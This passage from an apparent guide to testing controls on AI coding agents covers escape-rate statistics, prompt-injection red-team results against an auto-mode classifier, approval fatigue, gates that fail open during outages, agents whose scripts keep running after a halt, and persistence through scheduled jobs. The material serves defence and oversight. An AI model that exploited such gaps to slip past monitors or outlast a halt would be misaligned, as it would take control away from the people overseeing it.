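| Unapproved code reaches customers | Images running on the servers | Deployment and merge records | Programs edited in place |
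| Data leaves | Firewall's record of outgoing connections | Proxy's log | Uploads to permitted services, and anything a vendor-hosted agent sends on |

The comparison itself needs a test. The company can remove one entry from a copy of the gateway's log and check whether the program reports the missing entry, much as Zhu and Wang planted errors in their inventory.

### What 300 clean tests prove

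Suppose the company runs 300 independent trials and nothing escapes. If each trial had a chance *p* of an escape, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without an escape, the upper bound on the escape rate is about 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, more than 95 of every 100 such test series would include at least one escape. At 10,000 actions a month, a 1 per cent rate would still mean 100 escapes a month. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 trials without an escape.

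The bound applies only to the mix of routes in the sample. If the company spreads 300 trials evenly over 12 routes, each route gets 25, and the bound for any one of them is roughly 12 per cent.

Independence is hard to achieve, as a test of Claude Code's auto mode shows. In this mode, a classifier model sorts actions into safe and risky, reviewing tool calls in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs, an outside tester that Anthropic hired, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models.

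If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4 per cent. But the ten attempts at each scenario tend to end the same way. If they always did, the test would amount to 72 trials and the bound would be about 4 per cent. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who tuned them against the current models might do better. The scenarios weren't trivial, since 5.83 per cent of attempts succeeded against Codex with its automatic reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated. Willison, who had predicted a disaster in coding-agent security for 2026, wrote that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem.

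A fixed rule, such as a firewall's list of addresses, treats the same request the same way until someone changes it, so one trial of each kind of request is nearly enough. Running many trials matters when the outcome can vary, such as when a model judges requests, a person approves them, or two actions race each other.

The tests cover only the routes that someone has listed. If a forgotten maintenance script holds a working database password, all 300 trials can pass while the script changes bookings every night. The record comparison would reveal the script because it starts from the changes, not the inventory.

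### Approvals that nobody reads

A route test can confirm that the gateway holds a deletion until someone approves it, but not that the person reads the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to the August report on auto mode. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless reading, since most of the commands are probably safe. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem to read some requests much more carefully than others.

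Anthropic's controlled study is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 per cent. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

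Anthropic sells the product and benefits if users accept fewer interruptions. The testers weren't working on their own code, so an engineer with a real customer database at stake might be more careful. The people who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers, which would exaggerate the decline. Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6 per cent is so low that the booking company shouldn't count a routine approval as a strong second check.

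The study also provides some evidence on whether two gates fail together. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so blocking every command that either one refused would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. If the misses had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. This suggests that the commands auto mode missed were also harder for people to recognise, although the numbers are small.

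Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. This makes sense if such changes are rare enough to get proper attention. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a prototype in which a small model approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person.

The booking company can test whether its approvers catch bad requests by occasionally sending them a harmless one that is plainly wrong, such as deleting a fictional customer's entire history as a "duplicate". It should tell staff that these tests happen. If approvers miss them, sending fewer and clearer requests is a better remedy than a reprimand, which won't make it easier to review 200 prompts a day.

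### Signs that a control is failing

Some failures show up in ordinary records before a test finds them.

| Sign | Usual causes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The exemption list keeps growing | Rules block legitimate work, and exemptions have no end date | Correct the rules and make exemptions expire |
| Approvals arrive within seconds | Too many requests, or requests that don't show the effect | Ask less often and show the affected records |
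| A credential appears from a new place | Someone copied it, moved the agent or changed a vendor's servers | Revoke it unless its owner can explain the move |
| A gate allows everything during an outage | A timeout or skipped check counts as approval | Make the gate fail closed, then test it again |

Exemptions can build up quickly. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line program had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic found the share rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts Python or a similar interpreter, which in practice permits almost anything. Auto mode suspends these broad rules until the user leaves it.

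### Rehearsing outages and halts

A gate that allows everything during an outage will still pass every test run while the system is working. The company therefore has to switch off the decision point, the gateway, the login service and the log store one at a time, ideally in a copy of the system, and check that a forbidden test action fails each time. The test should also include emergency access, because the two people who unlock the emergency credential will be locked out if they need the login service that has just failed.

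To test a halt, a company can have an agent start a script that writes a number to a test file every second. The company then orders the halt and notes when the numbers stop. A message that the run has ended doesn't prove that the script has stopped. Some of the frameworks Khan tested reported that a run had ended while a tool was still working, and even a central halt like OpenAI's may leave a script running.

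Some decisions take too long to make during an incident. Saul (2026), who runs the AWS team that helps customers respond to incidents, advises organisations to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking production, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. SANS, a security training organisation, has a readiness checklist with two questions that suit a company with several vendors. One is whether the response plan covers a vendor whose internal test breaks into the company's systems. The other is whether the company could switch to a different model if its provider refused to process evidence during an incident.

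### The October 2026 incident practices

The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA contains ten voluntary practices for managing incidents with agents. The "super intelligence" (SI) in its title is the US government's "now-preferred term" for AI, according to CyberScoop, and doesn't mean that the systems surpass human intelligence. Companies that deploy agents are not the main audience, but the agencies say the practices may also apply to them.

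Four of the practices would help if the booking company traced one of the nine unexplained changes to Codex:

- **Validate and secure the monitors.** The company can send a harmless forbidden action every hour and raise an alarm if the monitor doesn't report it. Otherwise a dead monitor looks the same as a quiet day.
- **Collect, retain and analyse evidence.** The agencies also recommend single-use machines where possible, and a machine that disappears after each job takes its local logs with it. The company should copy those logs elsewhere while the job runs.
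- **Mitigate and shut down the activity.** The agencies want a policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, with systems that can carry them out automatically.
- **Verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes.** The company should replace any credentials Codex could read and look for scheduled jobs, new accounts or stored notes that would outlast the halt.

Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, summarises the response stage as collecting and analysing evidence, then shutting the activity down. A company shouldn't follow that order literally while an agent is deleting bookings. If the logs are already on another server, the company can halt the agent at once and investigate afterwards. According to CyberScoop, the agencies also want executives, once they know the risks, to help decide whether to pause or restart a project.

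The guidance excludes actions that result mainly from prompt injection from its definition of a "control incident", so whether the change counts depends on its cause. The announcement by NSA (2026) uses a looser description that covers significant actions outside the user's intent, which could include injected ones. The booking company should investigate injected actions and other actions the same way and classify them later. It should also record near-misses, such as a working password that nobody has yet misused. The guidance defines near-misses as events that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without causing one.

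Methods for some of this testing are still developing. NIST's November 2026 bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, lists monitoring and evidence collection among areas for future work.

### Testing again after a change

A repair needs testing on new cases, because it may work only against the ones that prompted it. Apollo Research, a safety company, showed Anthropic a set of synthetic attacks that had got past auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tried a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks in this set that it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. The booking company should therefore run both its old tests and new ones after a repair.

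When someone outside the company owns an MCP server, they can change it at any time, and agents may start using its new tools before the company knows about them, as ION Analytics reports. The company can save each server's list of tools, compare it with the current list every day, and have the gateway block any new or altered tool until someone has added its routes to the inventory and tested them.
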